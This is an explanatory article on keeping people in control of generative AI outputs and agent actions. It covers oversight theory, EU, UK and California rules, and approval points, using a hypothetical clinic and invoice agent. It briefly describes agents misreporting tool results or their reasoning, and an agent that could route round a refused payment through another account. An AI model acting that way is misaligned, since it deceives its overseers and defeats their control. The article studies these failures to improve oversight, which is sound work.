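# How to keep people in control of what generative AI systems produce and do

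## What it means for a person to control an AI system's output

A generative AI system produces open-ended output such as text, code, images or plans, and is usually built on a large language model. Some systems only answer questions, while others, called agents, carry out several steps by themselves using tools such as email, files or a browser. A tool call is an agent's request to do something outside the model, including exact details such as the file or recipient. A reviewer is the person who decides whether an output is used or an action goes ahead.

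Human oversight is the general name for the reviewer's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who reads everything but misses the errors that matter is ineffective.

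In a hypothetical clinic, a language model drafts replies to 400 patient messages a day, and a nurse or doctor sends, edits or discards each draft. Reading them all takes six hours and 40 minutes of staff time at one minute per draft, or 20 hours at three minutes. In a hypothetical small company, an AI agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with orders, prepares payments, files the documents and writes to suppliers. One invoice may need a dozen tool calls. An accounts employee must approve every payment, but the agent files documents and sends routine email without her approval, though she can watch a log and halt it. The clinic's main concern is that a patient will believe something wrong in a reply, while the company is mostly concerned about losing money and files that it may not be able to recover.

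### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

Before generative systems, a reviewer typically had to judge whether a single prediction or risk score was correct, which was already difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that long text or code often has no single correct answer to check against. For example, there are many good ways to reply to a patient who has missed a dose, but one wrong clause can make a reply dangerous.

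In the clinic, the same question may also produce different drafts on different days, so a good draft on Monday is weak evidence about Tuesday's. Gaube and colleagues count the probabilistic, opaque nature of AI systems among the new difficulties for oversight. Fluency makes errors harder to notice, because an invented dosage reads as well as a correct one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took the smooth style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

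Agents generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully read them, and some of their errors occur where reviewers rarely look. An agent may call a tool that does not exist, call a real one with the wrong details, or misreport what the tool returned. Its explanation of its reasoning may not match what drove the action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, notes that agents can also reach right outputs for wrong reasons, so users need to review the process as well as the result.

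Having a person read everything does not solve the problem. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of pieces of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each action, she loses the efficiency that led her to delegate. If she only reviews patterns from time to time, she may notice harm only after it has built up from many small steps, none of which looked serious. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that effective oversight can undermine the reason for deploying an agent at all.

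### In the loop and on the loop

The standard remedy is called "human in the loop", a phrase that predates generative AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers studied pilots, drivers and gunners as parts of a feedback loop, in which a person saw an error on an instrument, corrected it and saw the result. A NASA series on the control of space vehicles listed "Man in the Loop" as a topic alongside rendezvous and docking. As machines took over the steering, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a different job, supervisory control, in which a person plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome.

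Weapons policy gave "human in the loop" a more precise meaning. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, and "human-on-the-loop" if it can do both on its own, under an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that a US Defense Department directive used the single term "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

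In machine learning, the phrase has another meaning. The person in the loop labels examples or gives feedback that a model learns from, and may have no say over any particular decision the finished system makes. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an agent now has all of these roles at once. The user has to prevent accidents, authorise consequential actions and supply material for further training through clicks and corrections.

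The phrase "in the loop" has so many meanings that it can reassure people without informing them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a control loop carries information to the person and instructions back to the machine, and that AI decision systems mostly lack this return path. The person is then "in the loop" only in the everyday sense of being kept informed, without being expected to act.

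*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A process with a person in the loop cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. A process with a person on the loop runs by default, but the person can prevent or change the result. On a well-known scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Although these levels are adjacent, if the person doesn't respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

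The same person can be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others. The employee in accounts is in the loop for payments and on the loop for filing, so the statement "our agent has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it names the actions it covers.

### Decisive control and informed understanding

A person has decisive control over a consequential effect when it occurs only if they decide that it should, and their refusal would have prevented it. This definition is close to Baum and Laux's gate, but it applies to the effect in the world, regardless of the process that produces it. If the office agent can respond to a refused payment by paying the supplier through another account, the employee lacks decisive control over the money, even though the approval step is a real gate in one process.

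Informed understanding means knowing what the output says or will do, what it is based on, and what is uncertain, well enough to judge it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or gets involved only after the consequential change has been made.

Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, as Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, comes close to giving its operator decisive control without understanding. Radar detects an incoming rocket and, within a split second, the system sends the operator a recommended response. The operator must decide at once whether to give the command to fire, or the interception comes too late. The operator is free to withhold the command, but has time to learn very little about the target beyond what the system reports.

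Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, understood a patient's case better than an AI system did, but he could only refuse to give the treatment himself, not change it. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the system flagged an elderly patient for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol, as Euronews (2025) also reported, called for a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and realised that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused, but the treatment changed only because a physician happened to overhear the argument and intervened. The alert was a prediction, not generated text, but a nurse who objected to an AI-drafted care plan would be in the same position.

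People who cannot change an outcome may also feel less able to understand it. In an experiment with simulated drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt a weaker causal link to a crash, than participants who had such a choice. These results are self-reported feelings, not tests of knowledge.

Engineering can do much more to ensure that a system waits for a person's answer than to ensure that the person understands what they are answering. Software can hold every payment until somebody answers, provided its builders have closed off other ways to send money. Design can make that person more likely to understand the invoice, but can't guarantee it.

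### Four conditions for effective oversight

An account based only on control and understanding leaves out the state of the person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and lists four things a person needs for that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

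Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation ignores by default. In the office, a halt button would be a pseudo-option if it froze the log on the screen but let the payments already in the queue go out. Causal power is a weaker requirement than decisive control, since a person on the loop also has it if they have a working stop button and enough time to press it.

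Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are present and what each possible intervention would do. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. But a nurse who sees the clinic's draft and not the patient's medication list lacks epistemic access, however carefully she reads.

A person has self-control if they can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. They can lose it through lack of sleep or because the job is monotonous. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a task so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The same can happen to the clinic's reviewer by the 380th draft of the day. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds the case of someone who steers the reviewer's actions with threats.

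Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four, means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A malicious reviewer does not, such as a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly, but ordinary incentives probably do more damage. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared has a reason not to look closely. So does a reviewer who must write a report after every override but not after an approval.

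Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An organisation that denies its reviewers time, information or the power to reject outputs therefore cannot fairly blame them for what gets through. Gaube and colleagues call such arrangements an illusion of human control, because people bear responsibility for harm they lack the agency to prevent.

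An obvious weakness of the account is that it requires "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge without saying how much is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a chatbot and overseeing a reactor require different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That seems right, but it means the four conditions can only help identify where oversight might fail. Showing that a given arrangement is good enough would require measuring what reviewers actually catch.

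### Bainbridge's argument

A reviewer can meet all four conditions on the day a system goes live and fail them a year later. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. It starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

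Both remaining jobs are worse than the original one. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, so an experienced operator may have lost it after years of monitoring. The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The process also behaves strangely in an emergency and requires more skill than usual.

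People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that if a company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, monitoring it is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

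Some of these findings apply to generative AI better than others. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly, because a nurse reviewing 400 drafts has plenty to read and only the errors are rare, whereas someone monitoring a dial may see no change at all. Her operators also had clearer standards to check against. Baum and colleagues note that supervisory control developed around physical systems with clear ground truth. A letter to a patient does not have a correct wording in the way that a boiler has a correct pressure. The point about decaying skill seems to carry over best. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the overseer's skill, though some of their evidence comes from users' own reports and early studies. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a document to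 evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people, because the work itself no longer provides any practice. On her reasoning, a clinic whose AI-drafted replies are nearly always right would have to spend more on keeping its nurses able to write them themselves.

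## Choosing which decisions a person must make

An organisation has to decide in advance which outputs a person must review and which actions a person must approve. If the clinic's staff read all 400 drafts at the same pace, they give directions to the car park as much attention as advice about a blood thinner. The accounts employee would be worse off if she had to approve every tool call. With fifty invoices a day and a dozen calls for each, she would get 600 requests, and only about 50 of them would move money.

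Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance group Marsh, suggest in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifying where a system makes consequential decisions, such as those with financial, legal or health-related outcomes. In their view, a chatbot that tells customers where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person involved. They add that a person can make results worse. For example, someone who keeps intervening in a program that removes noise from photographs will probably introduce errors.

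Whether a decision is consequential is a reasonable first filter, but it is too coarse for an agent that takes a dozen different steps to process each invoice. Four properties of an output or action help determine whether a person must decide: how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, who would bear the consequences, and whether the underlying judgement is about values or facts.

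### Sorting outputs and actions

Severity means the damage from the worst plausible error. Most mistakes in a payment run may be small duplicate payments, but one transfer to a fraudster could cost a month's revenue. The likelihood of an error matters too, but there is good reason to sort decisions by severity first. Likelihood can change with every new model or prompt, while a payment to the wrong account does the same damage whichever model made it.

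An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state before the harm occurs, without too much expense or effort. Misfiling a document is reversible if somebody notices. Sending a letter to a patient usually isn't, because an error in it could lead the patient to take a double dose before the clinic's correction arrives.

People outside the organisation usually need more protection than colleagues, because they may not know that a model was involved and have no log to consult. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a useful list of what a decision can affect: finances, employment, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. The ICO also warns that a decision with little effect on most people can have a large effect on a child or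 someone at risk. It wants organisations that can't reliably identify these people to protect everyone. The same reasoning applies to sorting, so the category should suit the most vulnerable person likely to receive the output.

A question is one of fact if better information would settle it, and one of value if it would not. Whether an invoice matches an order is a question of fact, and a program can usually answer it more reliably than a tired employee. Whether to drop a loyal supplier who keeps delivering late is a question of value. Two sensible managers could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, and the company needs someone who can be held accountable for the choice.

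Many judgements combine facts and values. Whether a message is "urgent" depends on the patient's symptoms and on how many false alarms the clinic will accept to avoid missing an emergency. People can often settle the value question once by setting a rule, then let software apply it. In an example from the ICO, a business decides which payment cards it accepts and its system takes or rejects cards accordingly, so a person has made the decision even though nobody looks at the individual card.

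It helps to ask first whether the system should do the task at all. If an error would be severe and the reviewer would have no good way to spot it, an approval step adds little, and the action belongs under "never". If a reviewer could spot the error, a person should decide wherever the harm would be severe or hard to undo, or where the system would be making a value judgement about an outsider. A person can step in where mistakes are mild or reversible and somebody will notice them in time. The rest can be automatic. The table applies these rules to ten outputs and actions from the two hypothetical workplaces.

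| Output or action | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: giving a patient the first news of a serious diagnosis | Never | The patient needs somebody to question, and how to break the news depends on the patient. |
| Clinic: advising a patient to change a dose | A person decides | The patient may act within minutes, and a correction cannot undo a dose already taken. |
| Clinic: refusing a repeat prescription | A person decides | The refusal cuts off treatment and weighs one risk against another. |
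| Clinic: sorting messages that mention no symptoms into queues | A person can step in | Staff who work through the queues can move a misplaced message the same day. |
| Clinic: confirming an appointment time | Automatic | A program can compare the time with the calendar. |
| Office: changing a supplier's bank details because an email asks for it | Never | The email may be forged, and it would be the only evidence on the approval screen. |
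| Office: paying an invoice | A person decides | The company may not get the money back. |
| Office: ending a supplier's contract | A person decides | The letter has legal effect, and the choice is one of value. |
| Office: filing an invoice | A person can step in | The employee can move the file back, as long as the agent cannot delete the original. |
| Office: comparing an invoice total with the order | Automatic | The sum has a right answer, and any mismatch goes to the employee. |

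"Never" means that the system cannot do the thing even with approval. Changing a supplier's bank details belongs in this category because a fraudster can write a convincing request in the supplier's name, and an employee who sees only that request has nothing to check it against. An approve button would let her authorise the change without knowing whether the request was genuine. Instead, she should ring the supplier on a number the company already holds and make the change herself.

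The same tool can appear in several rows. An agent with permission to send email can acknowledge an invoice or end a contract, so granting permissions tool by tool does not separate the decisions a person must make from the rest. The content of a message can also change which row it belongs in. An appointment confirmation that includes a line about stopping a medicine before the visit is medical advice and belongs with the dose changes. The clinic could keep such lines out of confirmations by filling in a fixed template instead of letting the model write freely.

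The label "a person can step in" is the easiest to misuse, because it is true only while someone is watching and has time to act. If the employee opens the log only on Fridays, filing is automatic from Monday to Thursday, and the company should ask whether it would accept automatic filing on those days.

If 150 of the clinic's 400 daily messages only need an appointment confirmed, automating those replies would save two and a half hours of review a day, at one minute per draft. Staff could spend that time on the dose changes, but there is a risk that the clinic would cut their hours instead.

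### The EU AI Act

An organisation isn't entirely free to do its own sorting, because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These come in two main groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI in the products they cover can also be high-risk. The invoice agent is probably in neither group, but the clinic's drafting tool could be high-risk if it triages emergency patients or counts as a medical device.

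Article 14 sets the oversight rule, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

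Article 14 then describes what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output. They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

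The wording about a safe state matters for agents. A button that stops the invoice agent between recording a payment and sending it would leave the accounts wrong, and arguably wouldn't meet the rule. The wording on automation bias is weaker, because the provider only has to enable the overseer to remain aware of the tendency, and an overseer who knows about a bias can still give in to it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. A person who monitors the system and can override it may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

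The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A temp who has never seen the underlying work lacks competence, and a clerk who needs a manager's signature to disagree with the software lacks authority. "Support" presumably includes time, though the article does not say so. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, as Article 79 of the Act defines the term, they must suspend its use.

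Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

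### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whatever technology is used. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

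Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk approves every score. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if a language model writes "recommend refusal" on an application and the official nearly always agrees, the recommendation may count as the decision.

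CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, a decision the French regulator announced in August 2026. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention", and drivers could not earn through the app while suspended. The Dutch regulator also found that software had made some deactivations permanent. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report on Euronext. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, that Uber has stopped it, and that Uber has appealed.

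The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that automation could become the default in employment and credit. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the other EU institutions. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

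Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most automated decisions that significantly affect people. The organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, remain restricted. A clinic that let software refuse repeat prescriptions would need either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

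Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the person involved should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They must do this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are insufficient. Designing the system in advance doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

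This guidance is not final. The ICO began consulting on it in March 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming". The government can also use regulations to define what counts as meaningful involvement.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services than for everyone else, who must have someone take part in the decision. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An official who could have objected but never looked would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

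California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes a three-part test for that involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This test is more specific than the EU's wording in that a reviewer who looks only at the model's summary, when other relevant information exists, does not satisfy it. Where the rules apply, according to the National Law Review, Californians can opt out in certain contexts and can ask how the technology contributed to significant decisions about them.

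In all three places, human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO tells employers that they can either involve a person meaningfully or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. However, the cheapest option is to appoint a reviewer, call the involvement meaningful and provide no safeguards. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

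### The use of force

Military policy is less specific about how much control people must have. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term that can vary by weapon, type of warfare and even function within the same weapon. People can exercise that judgement over how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the directive does not require an operator to approve every target. It does require senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

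Critics of autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave that phrase an influential two-part definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

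Ordinary ideas of oversight include an approval step, but neither condition mentions one. An invoice agent could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual payments if it reliably stopped paying when a supplier looked fraudulent and a finance director understood and answered for it. The same agent could fail them even with an approval step if it ignored signs of fraud and the employee who approved payments did not understand what it could do. The account is useful for asking who understands and answers for a system as a whole, but it is harder to use as a test, because an organisation would have to say whose reasons count and then show that the system responds to them in untried situations.

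### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most oversight rules wrongly assume people can do what the rules ask of them. He found that people defer to automated advice, struggle to tell good advice from bad, and often override it in ways that add errors or bias of their own. He concluded that a rule relying on this safeguard makes a flawed system look acceptable, and shifts the blame from the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it to the employee told to oversee it.

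In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges would still use their own discretion rather than let the score determine the sentence. But judges who cannot see how a score works will find it hard to correct.

Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that justification. An agency without such evidence could not cite human oversight as a reason to go ahead. Dinstein and Kim hold a milder version of this view, warning that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

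Green's evidence comes mostly from systems that produce scores and predictions. Generated text can be easier to check, because a nurse who reads a draft reply can sometimes see exactly which sentence is wrong, while a judge looking at a risk score can't locate an error that way. But the nurse also has far more to read. Green's first claim may therefore hold for some generative tasks and not others, so it needs testing for each one.

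There is still a good case for keeping the rules. A regulator can fairly easily establish whether anyone took part in a decision, and Uber's drivers could complain because Article 22 requires a person to be involved. Without such a rule, a company could automate dismissals with no reviewer and no duty to hear an appeal. The duties on deployers can also help the reviewer. A nurse whose clinic gives her 20 seconds per draft could, where Article 26 applies, point to its requirement of "necessary support". Green's own remedy has a limited reach because it depends on public approval before adoption, and no elected body is going to review a small company's invoice agent.

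Green's demand for evidence could be added to the existing rules. Article 14 already says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could read that as a requirement to show how many errors reviewers catch. Green seems right about the weak point of the present rules, which is that an organisation can get legal credit for a reviewer whose performance nobody has measured. A company that sorts its decisions carefully can make the same mistake if it treats every row marked "a person decides" as safe.

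## Choosing the point at which the person steps in

Once a company has put payments under "a person decides", it still has to choose when that person decides. The accounts employee could set spending limits before the agent starts, approve its plan for the day, approve each payment, watch it work, or review the completed payments in the evening. Generally, stepping in later lets her see more of what the agent does but change less of it.

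Some evidence about how people choose when to step in comes from programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They chose experienced developers, of whom 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, so the results heavily reflect one company's habits. The developers described setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Their answers fall into these stages partly because the interviewers asked what they did before, during and after a task.

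### Before the agent starts

A company can still change everything when it sets an agent's goal and limits. It can forbid a tool, cap payments at €5,000 or tell the agent to leave disputed invoices alone. But it can't foresee which cases will come up, and a rule written in January may not fit a supplier who starts invoicing in dollars in March. Setting the goal and limits might take a few hours at first and some upkeep after that, which is little work for an agent that processes thousands of invoices.

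People often don't choose when to step in. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly improved a file of standing instructions, but a third just used the default mode. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, partly because they relied on the prompt for each task and neglected standing instructions. Instructions only make the agent more likely to comply, whereas a cap in the bank's own system holds even if the agent ignores it.

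Some products let users decide in advance when to step in. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that let users define what the agent may do on its own. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Anthropic's browser agent has settings that range from "Manually approve" to "Skip all approvals", under which the agent doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. A user who picks that last setting has in effect approved most of the actions the agent would later have asked about.

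A plan gives the person something more concrete to judge. She can strike out a step or choose a different approach in minutes, while correcting finished work may take hours. The developers put a lot of effort into this stage to reduce later review. They split big jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to guide the agent. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. In one developer's example, someone asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T, and the agent writes a program with that one stop built in, when a better program would let the user set how long to stop.

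A plan can't include what the agent has yet to find out. "Pay Hartley Supplies for order 311" doesn't show the account number if the agent hasn't opened the invoice, and approving that line doesn't guarantee the agent will do only that. Yet at least five of the developers treated the plan as an accurate guide to the agent's work. One of them said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another of the five had seen an agent make an important technical decision and contradict it hours later. Relying on the plan may be reasonable for a small coding task, where the agent has few chances to depart from it. It is riskier for payments, because a single step outside the plan can lose the money.

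### Approving a single action

A request to approve one action can come late enough to show the real details, such as the amount of a payment and the receiving account. The person can still stop the action, as long as software outside the model holds it until they answer.

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent launched in January 2025, shows why designers like this point. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the model made 13 troublesome errors in 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected, such as shopping and managing email. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

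OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the instructions, which told the model to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding goods to a cart. In tests on 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, deciding on a job application. In a test with artificial examples, it refused 94% of such tasks.

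OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That looks optimistic as an estimate of harm prevented, because the 92% figure measures how often Operator asked for confirmation, and a user who is asked may still overlook a mistake such as the wrong name in the address line. The model also decided when to ask, so in the remaining 8% of cases the user would have had no chance to decide. The refusals had the same weakness, since the model refused only 94% of the time on tasks it was never supposed to do.

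Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, offers two versions of the approval step. With "user confirmation", the person can only accept or reject the proposed action. With "return of control", the agent sends the action and its details to the company's application, where a person can correct them or add missing information before the action runs. If the agent has found the right supplier but the wrong amount, an employee with only user confirmation has to refuse the payment and start again. With return of control, she can change the amount, but this takes longer and she can introduce a new error.

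Someone who approves actions one at a time can easily miss their combined effect. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result that nobody would permit. An employee might approve three payments of €4,000 but question a single payment of €12,000. Zhu and Cai also warn that prompts can be too frequent or too technical, or can arrive after the meaningful decision. If the agent has already emailed a supplier to say that the money is on its way, refusing the payment means breaking a promise. Approving 50 payments a day at one minute each also takes 50 minutes, and the agent has to wait whenever the employee is at lunch.

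OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which has also closed, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work asks for confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that could be hard to reverse, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, so a user who always allows a shop's site must still review a purchase there. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Asking then makes sense because someone who approves a task at the start can't know which details a website will request halfway through.

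OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes purchases by its agents that combine the user's approval with a security check on every payment. OpenAI's workspace agents for businesses are the closest product to the office example. By default, they need a person's approval for any action that can write data, but whoever builds the agent can change this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. An employer therefore needs to check its own agent's settings as well as the product's defaults.

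A product that asks for the user's input doesn't always wait for it. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, records that the old ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue if the user gave no feedback. That is convenient when the question is which font to use, but if the agent handled a payment this way, the payment would go ahead unless the user objected, even if they had never approved it.

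### Watching live

On websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, Operator used a "watch mode" that paused its work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A person who is watching can stop the agent before its next step, but has only the agent's own explanation of why it is taking that step. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* estimated that these explanations were wrong 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded very confident regardless.

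Watching takes more of the person's time than any other option, because a task that takes the agent 40 minutes also takes the person 40 minutes. It fails if the person stops paying attention. Watch mode could detect that the user had gone idle or left the page, but could hardly detect inattention in someone who stayed.

The developers rarely watched their agents, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They relied on rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect this was because the developers delegated small tasks, which an agent finishes quickly, so the finding may not hold for longer ones. Intervening midway didn't work well. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

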